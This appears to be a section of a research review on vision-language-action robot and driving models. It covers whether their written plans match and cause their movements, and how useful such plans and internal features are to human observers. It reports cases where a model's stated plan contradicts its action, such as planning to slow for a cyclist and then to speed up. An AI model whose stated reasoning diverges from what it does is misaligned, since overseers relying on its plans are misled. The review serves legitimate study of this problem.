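Wulff and Cangelosi studied finer changes in wording, but only on single steps. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and edited the instruction in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing a direction, naming an object that wasn't there, or deleting the whole instruction. They then ran the model on the edited instruction, replacing one layer's activations with those from the run on the original instruction. If this changed how well the model's prediction matched the human's movement, that layer was passing on information from the instruction.

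Testing every layer this way is slow, so they first estimated the effects with a mathematical shortcut. By this estimate, reversing a direction had the largest effect in the early layers of both models. For GR00T, naming an absent object had barely more effect than using a synonym. The shortcut's estimates matched the full test closely for GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09). The estimates for π0.5 need more caution, since the two methods even gave opposite results on whether restoring the original activations after a reversed direction helped or hurt.

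The study tested predictions without moving a robot, so it doesn't show whether a small error at one step would disappear when the robot takes its next picture or grow until the robot misses the object. The researchers also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, even when they had edited the instruction. If they changed "left" to "right", a model that correctly predicted a right turn would differ from the demonstration, and so would a model that responded wrongly to the edit. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore say that their results show the influence of language, not whether the model interprets it correctly.

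### Plans in words

Some models write out a plan before they move a robot. For example, DeepThinkVLA might describe where a stove's knob is and then write that it should turn the knob. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) presents such plans as a way for people to understand robots and correct them. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) cites some support for their use in correcting robots, an experiment in which rewriting plans from human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

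A plan explains a movement only if it matches the movement and helps cause it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a plan can match perfectly even when the model works out the movement some other way.

A robot's actions may not even match its stated plan. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's plans were always right on familiar tasks, and that most failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan. For example, the plan might be to pick up the soup, but the arm would take the cream cheese. Foutter and colleagues give similar examples from driving, including one in which a model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up.

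Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, measured how often DeepThinkVLA's movements matched its stated plans. When the plan was to grasp or release something, the gripper's fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. The 9.0% understates how well the plans match the actions, because the robot may write "grasp the pot" while its hand is still on the way there. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. When the plan was to release an object, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%.

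### Whether the plan causes the movement

To test whether DeepThinkVLA's plans affect its actions, Karnik and colleagues replaced or removed the plans and ran the same 100 tasks each time. The robot succeeded in 86% of tasks with its own plans, 89% with correct ones, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no plan. None of the differences was significant. Replacing the plans changed some gripper commands, but didn't shift them toward what the new text described.

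Trinh and colleagues got a very different result with the same model. They used the Goal tasks, where the picture alone doesn't show what to do, and changed the instruction to name the wrong object. Success on the original task fell from 97.3% to 11.5%. When they inserted the plan the model would have written for the correct instruction, success rose to 59.3%, rising on all ten tasks. They had predicted before the experiment that the correct plan would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38 points.

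The two results are compatible. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place and used tasks from all four sets. In most of those tasks, the scene also shows much of what the robot has to do, so the plan added little. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, only the plan still named the right object. A plan may therefore have a strong effect in one situation and almost none in another, and an observer can't tell which by reading it.

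The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 responded to its plans more consistently. In one scene, it planned to go through a junction because the light for traffic going straight was green, though its own left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted a plan to stop for the arrow, the model predicted a path on which the car slowed down. They also built a program that steered the model towards more accurate plans as it wrote them. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Similar steering made DeepThinkVLA's plans more accurate, but its success rate stayed at about 78%. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) also reports a strong effect when researchers gave a model an incorrect plan and kept the image the same.

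A robot that responds to plans in general won't necessarily respond sensibly to each one. Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 pictures of roads. Alpamayo 1.5 both identified the hazard in its text and planned a suitable movement in only 4.6% of cases. A model they trained for consistency did both in 7.6% of cases, or about five pictures instead of three.

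### What a plan tells an observer

People can learn a robot's goal from its plan if the robot follows the plan. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), participants imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and asking what it was doing. They read its plan one piece at a time and guessed which of three goals it had. They needed much less of the plan when the most informative steps came first. But that plan accurately listed what the robot would do, and the robot was not a vision-language-action model. Someone who read "release" from DeepThinkVLA and expected the gripper to open would be wrong more than half the times the fingers moved.

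In the study by Foutter and colleagues, people judged whether a model's reasoning fitted the scene and the car's movement, but they did not have to predict what the car would do. A better test would show people the plan and ask them to predict what happened next, with a second group making the same predictions without the plan. It would need to include failures, because a plan that helps people predict successful runs might make them slower to notice when something is going wrong.

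A mismatch between a robot's plan and its movement could warn an observer, but not very reliably. DeepThinkVLA completed 78.9% of its tasks in the runs where its fingers so often contradicted its plans, so an observer who stopped it at every contradiction would interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. Wu and colleagues automate this comparison. Their program simulates up to ten possible movements, and a vision-language model checks whether the outcome fits the plan before the robot acts. With a changed camera position and background, this raised success to 45%, more than 17 points above the next-best method. The program can't correct a bad plan, though, and outside a simulator it would need a good model of what each movement will do.

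### Standing beside the robot

Few studies of these models' internals seem to have involved human observers. Shi and colleagues say that theirs did not, and the experiments by Grant and colleagues and by Wulff and Cangelosi measured the models rather than people's understanding of them.

A finding about a feature can help an engineer narrow down where a fault lies and decide what to change. It is less useful to a person standing beside the robot, who can't see the activations, and it is usually an average over many runs of one model. Even if a screen on the robot lit up whenever its "drawer" feature became active, the person wouldn't know whether the robot was about to open the drawer, had just closed it or was only looking at it. Similarly, a saliency map that highlights a ghost doesn't show what the agent is doing about the ghost.

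Displaying the network's representation of the instruction could be even more misleading. Grant and colleagues used a model's activations to identify which kind of instruction it had received, with more than 99% accuracy, even where the instruction had little effect on what the robot did. Such a display might correctly show that someone had told the robot not to pick up the cup while the arm was picking it up. A person would learn more by asking for a different object, without moving anything on the table, and watching where the arm went.
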